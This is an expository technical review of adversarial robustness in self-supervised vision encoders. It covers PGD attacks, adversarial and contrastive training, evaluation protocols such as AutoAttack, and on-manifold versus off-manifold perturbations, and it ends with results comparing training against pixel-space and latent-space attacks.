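# Adversarial robustness of self-supervised learning: on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations, and adversarial contrastive training

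## Adversarial examples, self-supervised encoders and how their robustness is tested

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data, using a task derived from the data themselves, such as recognising that two crops come from the same photograph. This produces an encoder, a function that turns an input into a list of numbers called its feature vector, or representation. Engineers then add a small model on top, often a classifier that needs only a modest number of labelled examples. Many systems can share one encoder, so a weakness in its features can affect all of them.

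An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, even though the true label is unchanged. For example, a model might label a photograph of a cat as a dog after a change too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep giving the right answer under such changes. Researchers developed methods to measure it and train for it using classifiers with labels. Work on self-supervised encoders mostly reuses these methods, adapting them where labels are missing.

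### How small is "slightly"?

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. Suppose a classifier computes one score per class, picks the class with the highest score, and correctly assigns an image x to class c. Another image z is an adversarial example for x if the classifier assigns z to a class other than c, z is a valid image (every value lies between 0 and 1), and the distance from x to z is at most ε. Without the distance limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The ε-ball around x is the set of all points within distance ε of x, and the difference δ = z − x is a norm-bounded perturbation.

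The distance depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single value in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the changes.

A budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm is the most common setting for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Image files store each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most eight levels, about 3% of the full range. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, or 3,072 values in total, and the attacker can change all of them at once, choosing the direction for each. If every value moves by the full eight levels, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74 and an ℓ1 length of about 96.

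Budgets in the other norms describe different attacks. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, tested ℓ2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5 and ℓ1 budgets of 7.84 and 12. With an ℓ1 budget of 7.84, an attacker can switch seven values from fully dark to fully bright, or change every value in the image by less than one intensity level. A robustness figure "at ε = 0.5" therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the norm. In any norm, the budget limits only the size of a change, not whether the result stays on the data manifold, the set near which realistic images lie.

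### Finding the perturbation, and training against it

The standard way to search the ball is projected gradient descent (PGD). It assumes a white-box attacker, one who has the network's weights and can compute gradients through it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

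Here L is the classification loss, which is high when the network is wrong, θ is the network's weights, y is the true label and xᵗ is the image after t steps. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each value in the image, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every value moves by the same amount α. The projection Π then brings the image back into the ball if it has left, which in the ℓ∞ norm means clipping each value to the range the ball allows.

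With ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale, a stored value of 100 can move between 92 and 108. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the ball, which might put this value at 103. If the gradient's sign is then positive for three steps in a row, the value rises to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original image. Mądry and colleagues trained an ordinary network on handwritten digits, and its accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under this attack at ε = 0.3 (on pixel values from 0 to 1).

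PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point in the ball, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks lay far apart but had nearly the same height, and no run ended with an unusually high loss. They therefore conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better than PGD. This conjecture turned out to be too optimistic about how well PGD measures robustness in practice.

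Supervised adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Its objective is

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over labelled training pairs (x, y). The inner maximisation is the attack: find the allowed perturbation that hurts most. The outer minimisation is training: adjust the weights so that even this perturbation does little damage. In practice the two alternate. For each batch the trainer runs a few PGD steps, replaces the images with the results and takes an ordinary weight update on them. The label appears inside the attack as well as outside it, which is why the recipe does not carry over directly to unlabelled data.

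For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with ε = 8. Their wide residual network had a clean accuracy (the share of unattacked test images it classified correctly) of 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy (the share it classified correctly under a given attack) was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. The strength of the attack used in training also mattered. Networks trained on FGSM examples at large ε learned to handle those examples but had no robustness to PGD.

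Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a variant named TRADES. Its loss is the ordinary loss on the clean image plus 1/λ times the largest difference that an allowed perturbation can cause between the predictions on the clean and perturbed images. When they raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

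### How an encoder learns without labels

Most adversarial work on self-supervised learning starts from SimCLR. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) built it mostly from existing parts. SimCLR is a contrastive learning method, so it pulls together the features of two altered copies of the same input and pushes apart the features of different inputs.

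Training begins with a batch of N images. SimCLR makes two randomly augmented views of each image by cropping it, resizing the crop, distorting the colours and blurring the result. The colour distortion is important because two crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution. Without it, a network can match the crops by their colour histograms and learn little about what they depict. Chen and colleagues found that stronger colour distortion improved SimCLR's features but slightly hurt a network they trained with labels.

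Each view then passes through the encoder f, typically a ResNet (a standard convolutional network), which gives the feature vector h. A small second network g, the projection head, maps h to a shorter vector z. The loss acts on z. For two views i and j of the same image it is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

with the sum running over every view k in the batch except i itself. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature τ is a fixed positive number that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The pair (i, j) is the positive pair, and the other 2(N − 1) views in the batch act as negatives. Averaging over all positive pairs, in both orders, gives the loss for the batch. Chen and colleagues named this version NT-Xent, but the general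 name is InfoNCE.

As an invented example, suppose τ = 0.5, the positive pair has similarity 0.9, and the only two negatives have similarities 0.1 and −0.2. The fraction is then 0.76 and the loss is 0.27. If the positive pair's similarity drops to 0.1, the loss rises to 0.94. Computing this loss requires no label, so an attacker can try to increase it instead of trying to cause a classification error.

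Because SimCLR trains without labels, it treats every other image in the batch as a negative, even those of the same class. These same-class images are false negatives, and with ten equally common classes they make up about one in ten negatives.

After training, the engineer discards the projection head and keeps only the encoder. Classifiers on h were more than ten percentage points more accurate than classifiers on z, even though the loss is applied to z. Chen and colleagues suggest that the loss removes from z information about whatever the augmentations change, some of which is useful for later tasks. To test this, they added rotation to the augmentations and trained a small network to recover which of four angles had been used. Its accuracy was 67.6% from h and 25.6% from z, where chance is 25%.

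Other families of self-supervised methods change the task:

- BYOL uses no negatives and trains one network to predict the features that a second, slowly updated copy of it computes for the other view.
- DINO also pairs a student network with a slowly updated teacher, but makes the student match the teacher's probabilities over a set of learned categories.
- Masked image modelling hides parts of an image and trains the network to reconstruct them, so it has no pairs of views to compare.

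A method that only pulls views together risks collapse, where the encoder gives the same output for every input. Contrastive methods prevent collapse by using negatives. BYOL and DINO prevent it with an asymmetry between their two branches, as Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) explain in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*.

### What to put on top of the encoder

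An encoder on its own outputs no class, so researchers must add a classifier to test it. The way they train that classifier changes the result.

Researchers usually measure clean accuracy by linear evaluation. They freeze the encoder and train a single linear layer on its features, so the accuracy depends mainly on the features. SimCLR scored 69.3% on ImageNet with a standard ResNet-50 and 76.5% with a ResNet-50 four times as wide. The wider network's score matched that of a standard ResNet-50 trained on labels.

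To measure robustness, the tester attacks the encoder and linear layer together as one network, using the true labels of the test images. The tester can train the linear layer (the head) on clean or adversarial images. If the head is trained on clean images, any robustness has to come from the encoder, whereas an adversarially trained head can learn to rely on the features that change least under attack. Kim and colleagues introduced this second protocol as "robust linear evaluation".

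The third option, adversarial fine-tuning, unfreezes the encoder and trains the whole network on labelled adversarial examples. Because this changes the weights that self-supervised training produced, it measures how good a starting point they are.

Kim and colleagues applied all three to RoCL, an encoder they had trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 without labels. The robust accuracies below are percentages under PGD with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255.

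| What was tested | ResNet-18 clean | ResNet-18 robust | ResNet-50 clean | ResNet-50 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL, clean linear head | 83.71 | 40.27 | 85.99 | 43.56 |
| RoCL, adversarially trained linear head | 80.43 | 47.69 | 80.79 | 45.33 |
| RoCL, adversarial fine-tuning | 80.26 | 40.77 | 82.72 | 50.60 |
| Supervised adversarial training from scratch | 81.63 | 44.50 | 84.03 | 46.76 |

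In the ResNet-18 columns, the first two rows use the same encoder with identical weights and differ only in the head. The adversarial head raises robust accuracy by more than seven points, which moves RoCL from below supervised adversarial training to above it. With ResNet-50, the gain is under two points and RoCL stays below the supervised network.

The fine-tuning results are also inconsistent. Kim and colleagues write that fine-tuning improves on adversarial training from scratch, and the ResNet-50 figures agree (50.60% against 46.76%), but the plain ResNet-18 run was lower (40.77% against 44.50%). Fine-tuning ResNet-18 beat training from scratch only when they kept the contrastive loss, which gave 49.66%. These are single figures with no error bars, so differences of a point or two deserve little weight. In these results, whether RoCL is more robust than supervised training depends on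 the head and the network.

### Which attack

Robust accuracy is measured against a particular attack. A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

Croce and Hein found several ways in which PGD can miss adversarial examples. Its step size is fixed, and a poor choice leaves the search stuck. Taking more steps does not reliably help, because the loss tends to level off after a few. The usual cross-entropy loss causes another problem when a network is extremely confident. The network's probability for the correct class rounds to 1, the gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to move in. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant causes this failure. The measured robustness then goes up, although the network's decisions, and therefore its actual robustness, have not changed.

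AutoAttack tests robustness with a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls and return to the best point so far. One uses cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's scores. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries random changes, using up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

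AutoAttack was run on 49 published models without random components. In all but one case it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded ten points in 13 cases and thirty points in eight. One defence kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy version of AutoAttack's improved PGD and 0.00% against the other version. Accuracy dropped much less for models properly trained on adversarial examples. The model of Mądry and colleagues went from 47.04% to 44.04%, and TRADES from 56.43% to 53.08%.

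A gap of about three points is therefore normal even for a sound defence, and many of the improvements reported in this field are no larger. A PGD figure for one method cannot fairly be ranked against an AutoAttack figure for another. The RoCL results above are PGD figures. Kim and colleagues raised the number of steps from 20 to 100, which lowered robust accuracy only from 40.27% to 39.74%, but adding steps does not change the type of attack, and the failures that Croce and Hein describe mostly appear under a different one.

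AutoAttack also gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound. For one digit classifier, accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, close to the minimum of 93.32% that the classifier's designers had proved.

### Absolute accuracy or relative drop

Two papers can run the same attack on the same models and still disagree about which is more robust, because they report different quantities. Absolute robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still gets right under attack. Relative drop is the share of its clean accuracy that the attack destroys:

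relative drop = (clean accuracy − robust accuracy) / clean accuracy

Consider two invented models. Model A has 90% clean accuracy and 45% robust accuracy. Model B has 60% and 36%.

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 45% | 50% |
| Model B | 60% | 36% | 40% |

Model A is more robust by absolute accuracy, since it gets nine more images in every hundred right under attack, but model B is more robust by relative drop, since it loses a smaller share of its original accuracy. Both calculations are correct. Zhang and colleagues split robust error into natural error (images the model gets wrong even without an attack) and boundary error (images it gets right until someone perturbs them). Model A has 10% natural error and 45% boundary error, while model B has 40% and 24%. Both kinds of error lower absolute accuracy under attack, whereas relative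 drop measures only boundary error, as a share of the images the model got right before the attack.

Absolute accuracy under attack is more useful than relative drop for choosing which of two models to deploy where it may be attacked. A bad model can have a small relative drop. For example, a classifier that gives the same answer to every image has 10% accuracy on ten balanced classes, with or without an attacker, so its relative drop is zero. Relative drop is more informative when the models have similar clean accuracy, or when the question is about the stability of the features rather than the finished system.

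The reversal also happens with real models. Çağatan and colleagues compared seven self-supervised encoders with a supervised one on ImageNet, mainly by the percentage drop in accuracy under attack. SimCLR's accuracy fell from 68.9% to 32.1%, a relative drop of 53%, and the supervised network's fell from 76.1% to 34.5%, a relative drop of 55%. SimCLR is slightly more robust by their measure, but the supervised network classified more images correctly under attack. Their adversarial scores are also averages over several attacks, whereas AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any one attack succeeds. If the same networks were scored by the worst case over those attacks, their accuracy would be no higher and probably a good deal lower.

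## What on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations are

A norm budget limits how far an attacker can move an image, but not in which direction. On-manifold perturbations lead to other realistic images, such as a slightly brighter version of a cat photo. Most directions are off-manifold and lead to images that no camera would produce, such as the same photo overlaid with faint static. The distinction matters because a network trained on realistic images learns how to treat brighter cats but may learn nothing about cats with static.

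### The manifold assumption

A manifold is a smooth, possibly curved surface of any dimension, such as a curve (dimension one) or the surface of a ball (dimension two). *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) states the hypothesis that high-dimensional data tend to lie near a low-dimensional manifold. A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space with 3,072 coordinates, one for each colour value. If the hypothesis holds, realistic images lie near a manifold in that space, and far fewer than 3,072 numbers are enough to locate a point on it.

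For example, one dataset consists of 698 greyscale images of a sculpted face, each with 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels. The images differ only in camera position, which takes two numbers to describe, and lighting, which takes one. They should therefore lie near a three-dimensional surface in a 4,096-dimensional space.

Nobody has such a list of causes for ordinary photographs. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) calls the assumption controversial for natural images and repeats two observations in its favour. Every image has very similar neighbours, reachable by small changes in contrast or brightness, and pixel values picked at random almost never form a meaningful picture. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) points out that the assumption cannot hold for data whose coordinates vary independently of each other. Neighbouring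 pixels in a photograph depend strongly on each other, so images are a good candidate.

The sheet's dimension is uncertain. The 2021 paper estimates between 25 and 40 for ImageNet. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight estimation methods on the same data. Their estimates for the sculpted face, which should be 3, ranged from 3.5 to 25.7. For handwritten 1s, they ranged from 7.9 to 84.7, although six of the eight fell between 7.9 and 13. It seems safe to say that the dimension is far below the number of pixels, but no exact figure seems reliable.

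Treating the manifold as a single smooth sheet is also a simplification. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) argues that image data lie on several disconnected pieces with different dimensions. Kindermans and Staats (2022) note in *When adversarial examples are excusable* that real photographs also carry traces of the lens and of file compression, which makes it very hard to decide whether a slightly altered photograph is still on the manifold. Experiments on natural images therefore need a stand-in for the manifold, and their results depend partly on how well it approximates the manifold.

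### The two definitions

Let M be the set of realistic inputs, and let x be an input in M with true label y. A perturbation δ is on-manifold if x + δ is also in M and still has true label y. It is off-manifold if x + δ is not in M. A change that turns a realistic image of a cat into a realistic image of a dog is neither, because the result is still in M but has a different true label.

Most small perturbations mix the two, and geometry offers a way to separate the parts. The tangent space at x is the flat space that best fits the manifold near x. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) describes it as the set of directions in which an infinitesimal move stays on the manifold. Any perturbation then splits into a part inside the tangent space and a part at right angles to it:

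δ = δ∥ + δ⊥

The tangent part δ∥ is the on-manifold component, and δ⊥ is the off-manifold component. On a curved manifold, this holds only for small perturbations, because a long straight step along the tangent leaves the surface.

The definition of an on-manifold adversarial example that later work mostly builds on comes from Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. An altered image x̃ qualifies if the classifier f gets it wrong while the original label remains the most probable one:

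f(x̃) ≠ y, and p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′

These probabilities come from the true distribution of images and labels, not from the classifier, and for natural photographs that distribution is unknown. A conditional probability such as p(y | x̃) is meaningful only where images can occur, so the condition keeps x̃ on the manifold. The condition does not limit how many pixels change or by how much. An on-manifold adversarial example is therefore an ordinary classification error, found by deliberate search, on an image that could have been in the test set.

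### An attack that stays on the manifold

To search only among realistic images, an attacker needs a function that produces nothing else. The usual choice is a decoder, written dec, which turns a short list of numbers z (the latent code) into an image. It may be the second half of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them, or it may be an image generator. The attack of Stutz and colleagues perturbs the code and leaves the pixels to the decoder:

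max over ‖ζ‖ ≤ η of L( f(dec(z + ζ)), y )

The pixel attack from the previous section adds δ to the image itself, so the loss it maximises is L( f(x + δ), y ).

The latent-space attack is PGD with the decoder placed in front of the classifier. It first finds a code z whose decoded image matches x. It then decodes z + ζ, computes the classifier's loss on the result, and backpropagates through both the classifier and the decoder to get the gradient used to update ζ. After each step, it clips ζ so that it stays within η.

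The decoder changes which weaknesses the attack can exploit. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is

∇ζ L = Jᵀ ∇ₓ L

where J, the decoder's Jacobian, is the matrix that describes how the image responds to small changes in each entry of the code. The columns of J point along the manifold. Multiplying by Jᵀ therefore discards any part of the pixel gradient that points straight off the manifold. A classifier can be extremely sensitive in those directions without the latent-space attack ever finding out.

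The two budgets are in different units. The pixel budget ε limits the change in colour values, whereas a latent budget η of 0.1 might allow a slight rotation in one model and a new hairstyle in another, depending on how the decoder maps codes to images. It is therefore difficult to compare the success of pixel and latent-space attacks, even on the same classifier.

Researchers still use this construction, for images and for other kinds of data. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) applies it to tables. The attack encodes a row, perturbs its latent code and decodes the result. It replaces the hard limit η with a penalty on the squared length of the perturbation.

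### Why a perfect classifier can be fragile off the manifold

A small invented example contains most of the argument. Suppose each input has 1,001 coordinates. The first is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the remaining 1,000 are always zero. The data manifold is then the line along the first coordinate. Take a linear classifier with weight 1 on the first coordinate and 0.1 on each of the others:

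score = x₁ + 0.1 · (x₂ + x₃ + … + x₁₀₀₁)

A positive score means class +1. Every data point scores exactly +1 or −1, so the classifier makes no mistakes.

If an attacker subtracts ε from every coordinate of a point in class +1, the first coordinate lowers the score by ε, and the others together lower it by 1,000 × 0.1 × ε = 100ε. The total is 101ε, so the prediction flips once ε exceeds 1/101, or about 0.0099. An attacker who leaves the first coordinate alone needs an ε only slightly larger, just above 0.01. An attacker who may only move along the data line has to change the first coordinate by more than 1, about a hundred times as much. By then the point is closer to the other class, and its true label has arguably changed as well.

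| Allowed change | Size needed to flip the prediction (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|
| All coordinates | just above 0.0099 |
| Only the 1,000 coordinates that are always zero | just above 0.01 |
| Only the coordinate that varies in the data | above 1 |

Random noise would not expose the problem. If each coordinate moves up or down by 0.0099 at random, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.03. The attack works because all 1,001 changes move the score in the same direction.

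The data do not determine the weights of 0.1. In gradient training, the update to a weight is proportional to the coordinate it multiplies, and 1,000 of these coordinates are always zero, so their weights keep their random initial values. A classifier with zeros in their place would be just as accurate on every realistic data point, but an attacker would need an ℓ∞ change above 1 to flip its prediction.

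Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the same thing happens in a small neural network. They assumed that the data lie exactly in a flat subspace and trained only the first layer. Let the input have d dimensions, of which ℓ are orthogonal to the data, and let k of the network's m hidden neurons be active at a given data point. With high probability, the gradient of the output in the directions orthogonal to the data has length at least

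√( kℓ / 2md )

If half the neurons are active and nearly all directions are orthogonal to the data, this is about 0.5. Moving one unit off the data then initially shifts the output by about half a unit. For comparison, data points in 3,072 dimensions with coordinates of about 1 have a length of about 55. When ℓ is much larger than the number of neurons, there is also a single direction that flips the prediction for any data point, though the distance required varies by point.

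Melamed and colleagues also show that starting training from smaller random weights, or adding a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero, shrinks the leftover weights. They tested smaller starting weights on handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions, attacking 200 points with PGD. Attacks off the data subspace then needed larger perturbations, while attacks within it needed perturbations of almost the same size as before.

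*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) objects that the vulnerability disappears if training runs to full convergence. The linear example supports this in the limit. If training keeps raising the first weight w while the others stay at 0.1, the attacker needs ε above w / (w + 100), which is 0.09 when w is 10 and 0.5 when w is 100. But the usual classification loss flattens as the score grows. At a score of 10 its gradient is about 0.00005, so w grows extremely slowly, and real training stops long before the leftover weights become negligible.

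Real data also vary slightly off the manifold. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) considers classes that overlap along the manifold and can be separated only by a faint off-manifold feature. The ideal classifier uses that feature and is robust, but gradient training converges very slowly in the faint direction, so the trained classifier is still fragile.

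How much unconstrained space does a real network have? Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from images of pure noise and changed each one until a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a chosen class more than 90% probability. They then measured how many directions the resulting images spread over, using the participation ratio:

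(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the images along one principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction, and it equals the number of dimensions if the variation is spread evenly. It was about 10 for real CIFAR-10 images of one class, and about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for images the network confidently assigned to that class. This network had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

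The samples began as noise, which already varies in every direction, so 3,060 is better read as a sign of how much noise-like material the network accepts as a cat than as a precise dimension. Labels are not the cause of the high ratio, since CLIP, which learns by contrastive training to match images with captions, had a ratio of about 2,650 in a comparable test.

### Where attacks on image classifiers go

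Stutz and colleagues tested the geometry on four image datasets. FONTS is a synthetic set of letters in computer typefaces. They knew the process that generates its images, so they had an exact decoder. EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CelebA (celebrity faces) are real datasets whose manifolds are unknown. For these, they trained VAE-GANs, which are autoencoders with an additional network that penalises unrealistic output, and used the learned decoders in place of exact ones.

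Their projection test takes an ordinary adversarial example, finds the nearest point on the manifold and measures the distance between the two. This distance would be close to zero if the attack had moved along the manifold, and close to the full length of the perturbation if it had moved straight off. They found that it was close to the full length, which means that ordinary attacks leave the manifold in an almost orthogonal direction. For example, a hypothetical perturbation of length 5 that ends 4.9 away from the manifold has an on-manifold component of only about 1.

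This result is weaker than it sounds, because almost any direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly orthogonal to a low-dimensional manifold. For a 20-dimensional manifold in a 3,072-dimensional space, a random perturbation has on average 0.65% of its squared length along the manifold, so it lies at roughly 85 degrees to it. The projection test therefore establishes that ordinary adversarial examples are not realistic images, but not that the off-manifold part of the perturbation causes the misclassification.

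In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel split adversarial perturbations into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. They used autoencoders to approximate the manifold's tangent space for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the examples they show, the off-manifold part of a PGD perturbation was almost enough to flip the prediction by itself, while the on-manifold part barely changed the network's scores. They also ran PGD with each step restricted to either on-manifold or off-manifold directions. The off-manifold attack needed a much smaller change than the on-manifold attack, and only a slightly larger one than an unrestricted attack.

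Off-manifold perturbations look like low-level noise around the object, while on-manifold ones tend to have a visible meaning. For example, a perturbation meant to turn an 8 into a 2 starts to open the 8's loops, and one meant to turn a plane into a ship makes the ground blue like the sea. This was harder to see on ImageNet because the perturbations were too small to change the look of an image with 150,528 values.

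Stutz and colleagues then tested the effect of more training data. They trained classifiers on sets of different sizes and measured the error on ordinary test images, under the latent-space attack, and under the pixel attack. With more data, the test error and the on-manifold error fell together, but robustness to the pixel attack barely changed.

This fits the linear example, where more points on the line would improve a classifier only along the line. It also supports the claim that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors. An attacker who searches among realistic images finds ones the classifier would also get wrong if they appeared in the test set. Training on latent-space adversarial examples improved accuracy on ordinary test images, which is consistent with this claim but does not show whether such training also protects against pixel attacks.

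In their last experiment, supervised adversarial training on pixel attacks made networks less accurate on clean images, but the gap closed with more training data. On FONTS, adversarial training needed roughly twice as many examples to reach the accuracy of ordinary training. Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy are not necessarily in conflict. If they are right, part of the drop in clean accuracy that Mądry and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10 came from a shortage of data. However, the ratio was measured on synthetic letters and may not hold for photographs.

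Kindermans and Staats repeated the comparison under tighter control. They generated 60 × 60 pixel drawings of curves and trained a network to predict whether each curve crosses itself. A program draws each curve from a latent code and can compute the correct label for any code, so the manifold and the labels are both exact. They trained the network on over 66 million images without repeating any.

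| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 98.75% |
| Strongest latent-space attack | 94.8% |
| Pixel attack, ℓ2 budget of 0.15 | 12.86% |

The pixel attack is very hard to see at this budget, yet it lowers accuracy by nearly 86 percentage points, while the strongest attack along the manifold lowers it by about four. The few images that the latent-space attack caused the network to misclassify were mostly ambiguous to people as well, with the curve close to touching itself. Doubling the resolution added pixels without changing what the drawings show. At the higher resolution, the network was more accurate on clean images (99.59%) and under the latent-space attack (98.62%), but more vulnerable to pixel attacks.

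To check the cause, Kindermans and Staats added random noise to the training images, which in effect thickens the manifold until it includes the attacked images. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. They note that a similar defence worked much less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in earlier work, and that this kind of defence becomes harder as the number of pixels grows.

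### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose an attacker changes the latent code of a handwritten 7 until the picture looks like a 1, and the classifier outputs "1". The classifier is right, and the definition of Stutz and colleagues excludes this case because 7 is no longer the most probable label. But the attack cannot check this condition because it has no access to the true probabilities. Stutz and colleagues assumed that each class has its own separate manifold. Kindermans and Staats object that this assumption often fails even for digits, since some 7s and 1s are indistinguishable, and that it removes the boundary between classes from the latent space.

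As they enlarged the latent-space attack, the true label changed more often. Accuracy against the recomputed labels stopped falling beyond a certain attack size, because the larger moves carried curves past the ambiguous region and made them easier to classify. Scoring the same attack against the original labels would have counted many of those correct answers as errors.

*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) runs a latent-space attack on MNIST digits that is meant to change the true label. The attack produces counterfactuals, images that show what would have to be different for the classifier to give another answer. These images are realistic morphs from one digit to another. Almost the same procedure can therefore produce an explanation when the true label changes, or an adversarial example when it stays the same.

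A poor generative model can make on-manifold attacks misleading in two ways. The decoder may produce blurred or distorted images that lie off the true manifold, so that off-manifold weaknesses are mistaken for on-manifold ones. It may also be unable to produce some realistic images, so that the attack misses on-manifold errors. These problems make it hard to interpret the results of *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), which approximated the manifold in two ways, one of them with a generative model. Contrary to the results above, it found that on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones, and it concluded that leaving the manifold may not fully explain adversarial examples.

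That conclusion may be correct, but approximate manifolds and budgets in different units could produce the same result. The drawings of Kindermans and Staats avoid the first problem, but they are far simpler than photographs. *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also avoids it, by building its training and test sets so that a known image generator, StyleGAN, defines the manifold. This makes the decoder exact, but the findings apply to generated images.

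Rotation and recolouring raise a different difficulty because they are realistic changes that are large in pixel space. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 20 levels out of 255 produces another plausible photograph, but the change exceeds the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its ℓ2 length is about 4.3, while the maximum within that budget is 1.74. Rotating a black letter on a white page by a few degrees can switch pixels along its edges between black and white, but the change is tiny in a latent code that has an entry for the angle.

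On-manifold perturbations can be large or small. Brightening an image by four levels, for example, is realistic and within a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is a poor guide to how a network handles large on-manifold changes such as rotation. The true label also limits how far a realistic change can go, since rotating a 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9. SimCLR's crops and colour distortions are mostly large, roughly realistic changes, but SimCLR samples them at random, while an attacker would choose the most damaging one.

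## Whether robustness to one kind of perturbation gives robustness to the other

If on-manifold and off-manifold weaknesses are separate, a network trained against one kind of attack should stay vulnerable to the other. The linear example in the previous section suggests they are, because training can change the weight on the informative coordinate without changing the weights on the thousand constant ones. Experiments with image classifiers mostly support this. But some theoretical work attributes off-manifold fragility to how the data lie on the manifold, which would connect the two weaknesses.

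### Training against each attack separately

*Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* replaces photographs with generated images so that the manifold is known. The researchers took 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images from ten broad ImageNet classes and trained the image generator StyleGAN on the training images. For each photograph, they searched for the latent code whose generated image looked most like it, then gave that image the photograph's label. Every image in the new dataset, OM-ImageNet, therefore has a known latent code and lies exactly on the generator's manifold.

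They then trained ResNet-50 classifiers in several ways. Ordinary adversarial training used five PGD steps on the pixels, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Latent-space training used five PGD steps on the code, changing each entry by at most η = 0.02. Dual manifold adversarial training (DMAT) adds the two losses together:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(g(w) + δ), y ) + max over ‖λ‖ ≤ η of L( f(g(w + λ)), y ) ]

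Here g is the generator and w is the image's code. Each training update uses two altered versions of every image, one attacked in its pixels and one in its code. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the attacks at test time use 50 steps.

| Training | Clean | Pixel attack | Latent-space attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| On pixel attacks | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
| On latent-space attacks | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 |
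| On both (DMAT) | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 |

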